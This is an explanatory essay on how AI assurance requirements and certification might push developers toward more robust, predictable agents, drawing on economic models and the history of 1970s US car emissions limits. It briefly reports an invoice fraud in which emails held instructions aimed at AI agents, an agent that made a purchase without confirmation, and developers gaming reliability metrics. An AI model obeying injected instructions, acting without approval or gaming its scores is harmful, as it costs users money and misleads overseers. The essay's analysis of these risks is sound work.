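# How Assurance Requirements Can Drive Progress in AI Robustness and Predictability

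## What are assurance requirements, robustness and predictability?

An assurance requirement is a condition that a developer provide evidence of how a system behaves before someone buys, uses or insures it. Governments impose such conditions on aircraft, medical devices and many other products, and private parties impose them too. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence about AI before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams have begun to treat AI governance as a contractual duty. For AI, much of the evidence concerns robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when conditions change, and predictability, which is how well people can tell in advance where it will fail. People disagree about whether demands for such evidence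 lead developers to build more robust and predictable systems or only to write more about the systems they have.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company might want an AI agent, a program that acts through other software with little supervision, to read its email and pay its suppliers. Similar products already exist. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across the apps a user connects, with rules the user sets and a separate check before the agent acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 these agents can also sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. OpenAI warns that its protections against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but do not remove it.

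*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud from October 2026 in which the senders asked for about $88,000 and included instructions for any AI agent that read the mailbox. Agents also go wrong when no fraudster is involved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Good records help to settle disputes afterwards but, as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes of Google's payment protocol for agents, they do little for a customer whose agent has bought something the customer never approved. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that six large banks had warned of fraud, privacy and payment risks from shopping agents.

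Before switching the agent on, the finance director would want to see an accuracy figure. The director would also want to know whether the agent treats the same invoice the same way twice, what it does when a supplier changes its template or the bank's software times out, whether an outsider can trick it, and whether it flags the invoices it is likely to get wrong. The size of the mistakes matters as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide the catastrophic ones.

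### Robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or because of an attacker. One European standardisation document on neural networks describes it as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that such abstract definitions give a developer too little to test. They want anyone who uses the word to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what").

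The choice of what to hold stable depends on which errors do the most harm. A filter that picks videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it rejects many harmless ones. A shop trying to catch shoplifters may accept false alarms. For the invoice agent, sending money to the wrong account is much worse than leaving an invoice for a clerk, so the company would care more about the share of wrong payments than about the share of invoices the agent handles.

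Researchers distinguish natural robustness from adversarial robustness. Natural robustness is robustness to changes that nobody intends, such as noise in an image, a supplier's new layout or an invoice in a language rare in the training data. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone designed to cause a mistake, like the October invoices. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a self-driving car needs protection from attackers but an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not.

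When failures come by chance, a tester can check a random sample of a thousand ordinary invoices, count the errors and expect roughly the same rate next month, provided the invoices stay similar. But an attacker can choose inputs deliberately. A fraudster who finds one message that works can send it ten thousand times, so a low error rate in that test does not limit the losses from fraud.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure natural robustness by running an agent on a set of tasks, then running it again after changing the wording of the instruction, the format of the data, or how reliably the agent's tools work. None of these changes should matter much. They divide the agent's accuracy after the change by its ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1. An invoice agent that normally gets 95 invoices in 100 right, but only 76 when the bank's software keeps failing, would score 0.8.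 An agent that gets 50 right in both conditions would score 1, so a robustness score means little without the accuracy figure. Most of the 15 models in the study coped well with faulty tools, but many still did worse when an instruction was rephrased. The study did not cover deliberate attacks.

### Predictability

Predictability is how accurately people can say in advance where a system will succeed, fail or behave differently, even if they can't forecast every output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a marketing team that wants a surprising speech from a language model but also wants to know beforehand that it will contain nothing offensive. The paper also describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger can check the map or the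 weather before deciding whether to set off. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so a passenger can base that decision only on the average.

Predictability can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and can choose between two agents. Agent A gets 900 right, and all 100 of its errors are among the 120 invoices in foreign currency. Agent B gets 950 right, but its 50 errors could be anywhere. If the company uses agent A, it can send the 120 foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and let the agent pay the other 880 without a mistake. If it uses agent B, someone must check all 1,000 invoices, or the company must accept 50 wrong payments a month.

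Agent A's advantage lasts only while its errors follow the same pattern. If a new invoice template also starts to cause errors, some will appear among the 880 invoices that nobody checks, so a loss of robustness can also make an agent unpredictable.

The agent can also provide the warning by attaching a confidence to each payment. Both calibration and discrimination then matter. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so 80% of the payments an agent marks as 80% certain turn out right. Discrimination means that the agent gives its successes higher confidence than its failures. If agent B reports 95% confidence on every invoice, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 50 bad ones.

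Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score to measure both properties together. For each task, they square the gap between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The score is 1 minus the average of those squares. Agent B, which reports 95% confidence on every task, scores about 0.95. Agent A, despite its lower accuracy, scores about 0.98 if it reports full confidence on domestic invoices and one-in-six confidence on foreign ones.

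How much predictability a buyer needs depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In the Princeton group's view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can still be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work. The same agent may be unacceptable if it acts without that review.

### From requirement to certificate

Few buyers have the staff to run all of these tests themselves, and a developer with a thousand customers does not want a separate examination from each one. Other industries have dealt with this through conformity assessment, which is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lays out the steps.

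Assurance starts with a requirement, such as a bank's rule that it will connect only agents that keep wrong payments below a set limit. A standard, which is an agreed document that states requirements, test methods or both, then makes the rule checkable. Anything the standard omits will probably go unchecked in the later steps too. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is safe.

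Next someone tests the product against the standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, classifies assessors by their interest in the result. The developer is the first party, a buyer or user is the second, and an independent body is the third. A declaration is a developer's statement that its own product meets the standard. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation does. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a declaration is generally enough when a failure would do little harm, or when penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards.

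An assessor may lack skill or be too close to the firms that pay it. Accreditation addresses this by having an authoritative body examine the assessor and attest that it is competent, impartial and consistent. In the United Kingdom, that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on how organisations manage AI. In September 2025, UKAS listed seven certification bodies that were close to accreditation for this standard, and twelve more had applications under way.

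The certificate covers a stated scope and, under the ISO/IEC definitions, provides no legal guarantee on its own. Surveillance means repeating the checks to see whether the certificate still holds, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer conforms. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission requires the bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace, check them and report every year. These later checks are more important for AI than for most products because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

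### Design, process and performance requirements

Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to explain the difference between design and performance requirements. A design requirement specifies a copper pipe of a given gauge and diameter. A performance requirement specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test to show that it does, and the manufacturer chooses the material.

A process requirement applies to the steps a maker follows and the records it keeps. For example, Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* that Suprema, which makes biometric access systems, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after an accredited body examined its policies, lines of accountability, risk controls and oversight. The standard covers how an organisation governs AI, so the assessment did not measure how well Suprema's products recognise faces.

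The kind of requirement affects how much developers gain from technical progress. If a rule demands copper, a manufacturer gains nothing by offering a better alloy. Similarly, a developer with a more robust agent gains little from a process requirement that its rivals can meet with similar policies and records. A performance requirement makes both improvements selling points, and Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible to avoid impeding innovation.

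Robustness is hard to measure because, unlike pressure, it has no units or gauge until someone specifies what must be robust and to what. Tamponi and colleagues complain that the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but gives no metric or threshold. Aviation is much more specific, with a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It combines partial evidence, since no single test covers everything that could go wrong. In a safety case for the invoice agent, its author might claim that errors will cost the company no more than $25,000 in an average year. Two smaller claims would support this. The first is that a clerk reviews every payment above $2,000 and stops the wrong ones, and the second is that the agent errs on no more than one in 1,000 of the rest. At 12,000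 invoices a year, that makes at most 12 errors of up to $2,000 each, or $24,000. The author supports each claim with evidence, such as approval logs and test results.

The assessor then looks for gaps, such as whether the agent could split one large bill into several small payments that no clerk sees, or whether the tests included hostile messages. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, adopts a suitable standard from accounting, which requires evidence to be sufficient, relevant and reliable. A mathematical proof may serve for properties that people can state exactly, but not for something as open to judgement as fairness.

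### More research or more documents

The familiar benefit of a requirement is that it keeps bad products out. Suppose five firms sell AI agents that process invoices, a bank demands fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000, and three already meet that standard. The other two lose the bank's business, and average quality rises without any firm developing something new.

The more ambitious claim is that a requirement can raise the return on safety research. If none of the five firms meets the requirement, the first to do so will have the bank's customers to itself, and work that looked like a pure cost becomes worth what those customers will pay. Cheaper ways to produce convincing evidence become more valuable for the same reason. Better average quality after a rule takes effect is weak support for this claim, since screening alone could explain it. A change in what developers research and build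 would be stronger evidence.

The Princeton results hint that they might. Over 24 months of model releases, up to mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Calibration and compliance with constraints still improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination improved little. The researchers suspect that developers had deliberately trained for the properties that improved. If so, developers can improve these properties when they try. But this is an inference from two benchmarks, and the study did not examine whether any outside requirement prompted the effort.

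A rival view holds that assurance requirements mostly produce documents. Documents usually cost less than research, so a sensible firm will choose them when either would satisfy the assessor. The current market for AI assurance gives this view some support. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) concedes that the quality of assurance services is unclear and that the technical standards behind them are still developing. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. It also warns that certifying assurance processes now could imply a consensus that does not exist. Performance requirements don't fully avoid the objection either, because developers can game metrics. Rabanser and colleagues caution that a firm could raise its reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults.

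AI certificates may be weak partly because AI assurance is young. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) drew on interviews with experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. Weak AI certificates are therefore to be expected at this stage on either view. The paper also notes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where safety concerns have driven top-down regulation. That is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the safety the regulation produced, because airlines and reactor operators also have strong commercial reasons to avoid accidents.

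## Would the market reward robustness without a requirement?

Developers already have commercial reasons to build robust systems. Customers stop using a product that fails them, and some sue. If these pressures were strong enough, an assurance requirement would add little except cost. The economic case for a requirement therefore depends on cases where these pressures are too weak.

### Reputation, repeat buyers and liability

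In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, explain how the market can reward safety. If buyers know how safe a product is, they pay less for an unsafe one or refuse it. A company that releases one anyway damages its reputation and may face lawsuits or stricter regulation. Companies that expect to keep the same customers for years have reason to consider these losses before release. In an ideal market, where everyone knows the expected harm from each product, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in safety.

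Repeat business can make a fault very expensive. If an invoice agent earns its developer $1,000 a month per customer and customers usually stay for five years, a fault that drives away ten new customers costs the developer $600,000.

Some AI buyers seem to behave this way. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure than competitors' models. By mid-2025, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from businesses that build on its models, compared with OpenAI's $2.9 billion. But Kahn attributes these sales largely to better performance on business tasks, particularly coding, so the figures don't show how much customers paid for robustness. Kahn also warns that buyers may care more about price as the gap in performance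 between models narrows.

Liability gives developers a similar incentive. A developer that must pay for the damage it causes will keep spending on prevention until another dollar of prevention saves less than a dollar of damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces reinforce this incentive when the accident hurts the customer. They do much less when it hurts someone else. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

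### Buyers cannot see quality

The market case assumes that buyers can tell a robust system from a fragile one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as an example of a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. The owner of a car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but a buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

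In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either, and buyers value the rest at about 0.56. At every price, buyers value the cars on offer at less than the price, so no cars are sold.

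Akerlof also explained why sellers in such a market have little reason to improve their products. Buyers judge every product by the average quality, so a good product raises that average and the return goes mainly to sellers as a group.

Suppose ten developers of equal size sell AI agents. Buyers value a robust agent at 100 and a fragile one at 60, and a robust agent costs 30 more to build. The investment is worthwhile because it adds 40 of value for 30. But buyers can't tell the agents apart, so they pay the average value for each. If one developer makes its agent robust, the price rises from 60 to 64. That developer spends 30 to gain 4, while its nine rivals each gain 4 without spending anything.

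The outcome is the same if all ten agents start out robust. Each developer would receive 100 and keep 70 after the extra cost. Any one of them could switch to a fragile agent, which would lower the price only to 96, and keep the whole 96. All ten have the same incentive to switch, so they all end up selling fragile agents at 60, although each would have kept 70 if all had invested in robustness.

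Akerlof described several institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed buyers retaliate by not buying the brand again. Both work best when faults show up quickly. If a weakness in an invoice agent affects one customer in 1,000 each year, most customers will never learn of it, and the developer may have replaced the underlying model before the others find out.

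People may fail to learn from experience even when feedback is immediate. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Participants who saw no quality information learned little about how common lemons were, although they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. However, the researchers replaced the ten systems after each decision, so no system could earn a reputation, whereas real buyers have brand names to go on.

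### What a certificate changes

Now suppose an independent body offers a test that costs 5, and robust agents always pass. Buyers pay 100 for a certified agent and 60 for any other. A developer that invests in robustness receives 100, pays 30 for the engineering and 5 for the test, and nets 65. A developer that sells a fragile agent without a certificate nets 60, so investing in robustness is now more profitable by 5.

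A fragile agent may also pass, with probability *q*. A developer that submits one pays 5 for the test, then sells the agent for 100 if it passes and for 60 if it fails. On average the developer nets 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) − 5 = 55 + 40*q*.

| Chance that a fragile agent passes (*q*) | Robust, certified | Fragile, takes the test | Fragile, no test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 55 | 60 | Invest |
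| 0.20 | 65 | 63 | 60 | Invest |
| 0.25 | 65 | 65 | 60 | Tie |
| 0.40 | 65 | 71 | 60 | Fake |

Investing in robustness is profitable only while *q* is below 0.25. Above that, developers do better by submitting fragile agents and hoping they pass. Buyers will eventually notice that certified agents fail as often as others and stop paying extra for them, which makes the certificate worthless to honest developers too.

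A more accurate test therefore creates a stronger incentive to invest in robustness. With a perfect test, investing earns 5 more than the next best choice. At a *q* of 0.20 it earns only 2 more, although the price of a certified agent is the same. The test must also be more accurate when robustness is harder to achieve. If robustness cost 34 instead of 30, investing would pay only while *q* was below 0.15.

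Retakes make the problem worse. If a fragile agent has a 0.20 chance of passing each independent attempt and its developer can retry without limit, the developer will need five attempts on average, at a cost of 25, and will net 75. That is more than the 65 from building a robust agent.

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, some participants saw an imperfect label of this kind. It showed each system's measured accuracy, but one lemon in three had a high score. Each right answer paid 30 coins. When three in ten systems were lemons, participants with the label still earned about 36 more coins over ten decisions than those without labels. The gain was about 24 coins with six lemons in ten, and there was no clear gain with nine.

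The researchers fixed the quality of the systems in advance, so sellers could not change it in response to the label. In the certificate example, a pass rate of one in three would make faking worth about 68, compared with 65 for investing. A test that passes some systems it should fail can therefore help buyers choose among existing systems without giving developers a reason to build better ones.

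### Harm to outsiders

Even with a perfect test, the market would reward only the robustness that buyers want to pay for, and some of the benefit goes to other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is a system that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent, and those victims may never have been customers.

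To include such harm in the earlier example, suppose that making an agent robust costs 50, that buyers will pay 40 more for a robust agent, and that robustness spares outsiders 20 of harm, perhaps because fraudsters can no longer hijack the agent to send false invoices to other firms. Robustness would then create total benefits of 60, which exceeds its cost. But developers would receive only 40 of that, so none would invest, even if everyone could see which agents are robust.

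Liability could supply the missing 20 if the outsiders could sue. They would have to find out which agent harmed them and prove it, which is difficult for the diffuse harms that the report describes. The developer must also be able to pay. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if its assets would not cover the damages it might owe. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

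### Research that rivals can use

A more robust product can bring a developer more sales, but competitors can often use the knowledge behind it. Trout lists these spillovers and the large upfront cost of safety research among the reasons to expect developers to do too little of it. Suppose a new method of detecting hostile instructions would cost $12 million to develop and save each of five developers $4 million. The industry would save $20 million, but a developer that funded the work alone would not recover its costs unless it could charge the other four.

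Patents and secrecy can limit spillovers, but secrecy also keeps useful safety methods from other developers. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless shares the company's safety research openly and sees it as a public good. Profit is evidently not the only motive for this work, and Askell and colleagues say the same of the people who run and staff AI companies. But a research budget that depends on goodwill is vulnerable when money or time runs short.

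Competition pressures developers to release quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews economic models of such races, including one in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. It treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers coordinate and collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

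This pressure depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may be small, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, developers have less reason to rush.

### A model of an AI supply chain

Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells several competing firms access to a language model. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model in a customer chatbot, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Accidents therefore harm the agencies directly, but affect the provider only through the fees that agencies are willing to pay.

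The parties move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust so that customers buy that amount.

Tsoy works backwards from the last step, since each party anticipates what the others will do later. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

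*cost* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

where *N* is the effective amount of safety data. The first term, *a*, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including ordinary production costs. The second term is the avoidable cost of accidents, and it falls as *N* grows. If *β* is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves it. An agency's own data count in full towards *N*, but the provider's data are less relevant to any one agency and count for less. Under one possible setting of the model, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's.

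Each agency adds data until one more example would cost more than it saves, which gives the agency a target for *N*. If the target is 500 and the provider's data are worth 100, the agency adds 400. If the provider's data are worth 200, the agency adds only 300, and the chatbot is exactly as safe as before.

Competition between agencies raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. With five agencies, moderately similar services and a *β* of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 76% above the industry's optimum. This is still slightly below the level that would maximise profits and customers' benefits together, so the agencies are not overspending from the public's point of view.

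More competition does not always bring more safety, though. As the number of agencies grows, each sells less, so it gains less from cutting its accident costs and therefore sets a lower safety target.

The provider may invest too little, because its data help every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit. Suppose more data would cost the provider 60 and save five agencies 20 each. If bargaining gives the provider half of the 100 saved, it collects 50 and does not invest. The agencies would pay the full 60 between them, but each negotiates its own fee and nobody arranges a joint payment.

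Tsoy then introduces a legal minimum for safety. If the minimum applies to the agencies' chatbots and is below their existing target, nothing changes. If it is above the target, safety rises, and the provider invests at least as much as before. (In an earlier model with different assumptions, weak rules can lower safety.)

When a minimum makes the provider contribute more data, the agencies reduce their own contributions by the same amount, as long as they are still adding any. A moderate minimum then saves the industry money, because one party does work that five would otherwise repeat, but it doesn't make the chatbots safer. Safety improves only when the provider's data alone raise *N* above the agencies' target. Under either kind of rule, a very strict minimum reduces profits so much that agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

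Tsoy limits these results to lower-impact errors that become rarer in a regular way as safety data accumulate, and excludes catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that the agencies know how much safety work the provider has done and that regulators enforce the minimum perfectly, so *q* from the certificate example is zero. All the investment goes into more data for known training methods, so the model is better evidence about spending on existing techniques than about the search for new ones.

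### How a requirement reaches research budgets

*The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024) asserts that regulation is needed to create incentives for research on containing catastrophic AI risks, but it does not test this claim. If the claim is right, the incentives have to reach the people who set research budgets. They could do so through market access, price, liability and insurance, or demand for measurement tools.

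Suppose selling to a bank would bring a developer $50 million in profit, and a research project would raise the developer's chance of meeting the bank's requirement from 40% to 70%. The project is worth $15 million to the developer, even if other customers would never notice the improvement. This incentive is strongest for developers just short of the requirement, and it gives those who already meet it no reason to improve further.

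A credible certificate lets buyers pay more for a robust system, as in the example where they paid 40 more. A graded score could also reward developers who have already passed for improving further, because each improvement might raise the price. How much buyers pay for certified safety is an empirical question.

**Liability and insurance.** A requirement can define what a careful developer should do and oblige developers to keep records, which makes it easier for victims to prove fault. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only shifts part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody invests more in safety. New liability for harm that no company currently pays for raises investment if safety work can prevent most of that harm. If it can't, the added cost may reduce profits and, as a result, safety spending.

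Insurers can turn a rare and uncertain loss into a yearly premium. As Trout describes, they can charge safer clients less, refuse to cover those that ignore a standard, and fund safety research. An insurer that covers most of an industry also has a reason to fund research that no single developer would, because the research can reduce claims from all its clients. But insurance can make clients careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout favours a specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally one that the developers own jointly, and expects that creating it would require legislation.

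**Demand for measurement tools.** Once a requirement is in force, developers, certifiers and insurers all need tests, so companies and universities can find funding to develop them. Better tests strengthen the other incentives. In the certificate example, a test that cut *q* from 0.40 to 0.10 would reduce the return on faking from 71 to 59, and building a robust agent, which returns 65, would become the best choice. But developers with fragile agents would prefer the old test, and they are among the certifier's paying customers. Buyers, insurers and regulators have to push for accuracy, because they bear the consequences when a fragile agent passes.

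## Have legal limits made other industries invent safer technology?

A legal limit can demand more than any product on sale achieves. The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* calls such a limit technology-forcing if it sets a result and a deadline, leaves the method open, and requires technology that engineers have shown to work only in experiments or pilot projects. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which limited car exhaust. Airbags arrived much more slowly under a similar rule. A 1962 law on medicines required better evidence from manufacturers.

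### Car exhaust before 1970

Exhaust mostly harms people other than the car's owner, so the market gave carmakers little reason to reduce it. In 1970, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, told colleagues that individual buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for emissions control, however much society needed it (Johnson, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, 2016).

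Carmakers already knew of a promising remedy, the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system whose metal coating helps turn pollutants into harmless gases. Dexter (1979) reports in *Case Study of the Innovation Process* that an industry research group judged it the most promising approach in 1957 but warned readers not to expect it on cars soon. Size, heat and noise were problems, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

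California tried to speed up the introduction of exhaust controls with a 1963 law that let regulators require them once they had certified that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters developed by teams of firms outside the car industry. Two months later the carmakers announced that they could meet the rule a year earlier, using their own engine adjustments and air pumps instead of the outside firms' converters.

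A law like California's gives firms a reason not to look for practical devices, because showing that a device is practical triggers the obligation. The US government later sued the carmakers for allegedly colluding to keep clean technology off the market. According to a chronology from MIT OpenCourseWare, the case ended in a settlement that barred them from exchanging unpublished policy on pollution devices. The chronology attributes the change of approach in 1970 to bad experience with rules that applied only once the technology was available.

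### The 1970 limits

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress set emission limits first and left carmakers to find the technology to meet them. Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief Senate sponsor, said it would ask industries "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". New cars had to emit about 90% less of each of hydrocarbons (mainly unburned fuel), carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

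| Pollutant | Limit for 1970 cars (grams per mile) | Limit in the 1970 act | Model year planned | Model year in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 (1.0 from 1981) |

The limits came with an assurance requirement. In the US, a carmaker must submit test results for each family of engines and get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell the cars.

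Carmakers objected strongly. Chrysler's head of emission control had told engineers in 1969 that "we've done the job", and estimated that going further would cost the country $10 billion. Ford executive Lee Iacocca warned that the limits could stop car production and do "irreparable damage to the American economy" (quoted in Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

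### Suppliers contradict their customers

The act let the EPA grant a one-year extension to makers that had tried in good faith and failed. By early 1972, General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo had applied. At public hearings that spring, carmakers said that technology to meet the limits was not ready for mass production.

Engelhard, a precious-metals company that was developing a converter with Ford, publicly disagreed. It said its device had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road, and later in 1972 it announced a full 50,000-mile test. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975, and had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. These were reasonable objections to the test, although Ford had by then ordered converters from Engelhard. Chrysler switched to another supplier. Engelhard's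 officials called this a punishment, which Chrysler denied.

The EPA refused the extension in 1972. In December it certified that a new Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without any converter, and both Ford and Chrysler took out licences to build it. But a federal court ordered the EPA to hear the carmakers again, and in April 1973 the agency gave them an extra year. Its interim limits for 1975, 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, were strict enough to push most carmakers towards converters. Time reported that the compromise angered environmentalists and carmakers about equally.

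Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. GM, which by one estimate had spent $215 million on converters, testified that the converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. Engineers had met earlier limits by detuning engines, which wasted fuel. Converters let them tune for efficiency again. Congress kept the interim limits.

According to the National Academies, no new car sold in the United States had a catalytic converter in the 1974 model year, but about 81% had a two-way converter in 1975. This device turns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. Its use also depended on oil companies supplying unleaded petrol.

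### The three-way catalyst

Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. They form at the high temperatures that help an engine burn its fuel completely, so changes that reduced the other two pollutants often increased nitrogen oxides. A single three-way catalyst containing rhodium can remove all three, but only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the catalyst removes far less of the nitrogen oxides, and with more fuel, it leaves too much of the other two pollutants.

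No ordinary carburettor could hold the mixture that steady. The solution was a feedback loop in which a sensor measures oxygen in the exhaust and a small computer adjusts the fuel many times during a drive. A GM vice president called three-way technology "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. In June 1976, California announced test results for a Volvo with such a system:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
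|---|---|---|---|
| 1977-model Volvo (grams per mile) | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Original limit in the 1970 act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.40 |

The figures allowed for 50,000 miles of wear, and the car used less fuel than dirtier Volvos sold in other states. Critics pointed out that the oxygen sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles and that nobody had shown the system working on larger engines. But Congress was then debating whether to drop the nitrogen oxide limit, and Dexter thinks the Volvo results probably helped keep federal limits strict. In 1977 Congress postponed the limits again and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram. The new limit was still strict enough that 69% of 1981 cars had a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both.

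Volvo did little of the technical work. Engelhard made the catalyst, and the German firm Bosch supplied the sensor, the electronics and the fuel injection. Dexter explains that catalyst makers were free to promote the technology because they had no other car products to put at risk and stood to gain a large new market. Volvo needed a selling point, because Swedish wages and a strong currency were making its cars expensive in America. It was also too small to expect much from lobbying Congress.

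The limits had unplanned side effects. Johnson traces the computer-controlled engine largely to the sensors and electronics that engineers added to control emissions, and finds that it made cars more reliable as well as cleaner.

Whether the law made the industry invent these devices depends on what counts as invention. Catalytic converters existed before 1970, and the law mostly helped make the two-way version durable, get it mass-produced and provide suitable fuel for it. Serious work on the three-way system apparently began only in the early 1970s, but that system also owed something to cheap electronics and Volvo's troubles, and Dexter describes its success as a fortunate mix of circumstances. Still, carmakers turned down certified converters in 1964 but fitted converters to most new cars within five years of the act, which is hard to explain without the limits.

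### What the patents show

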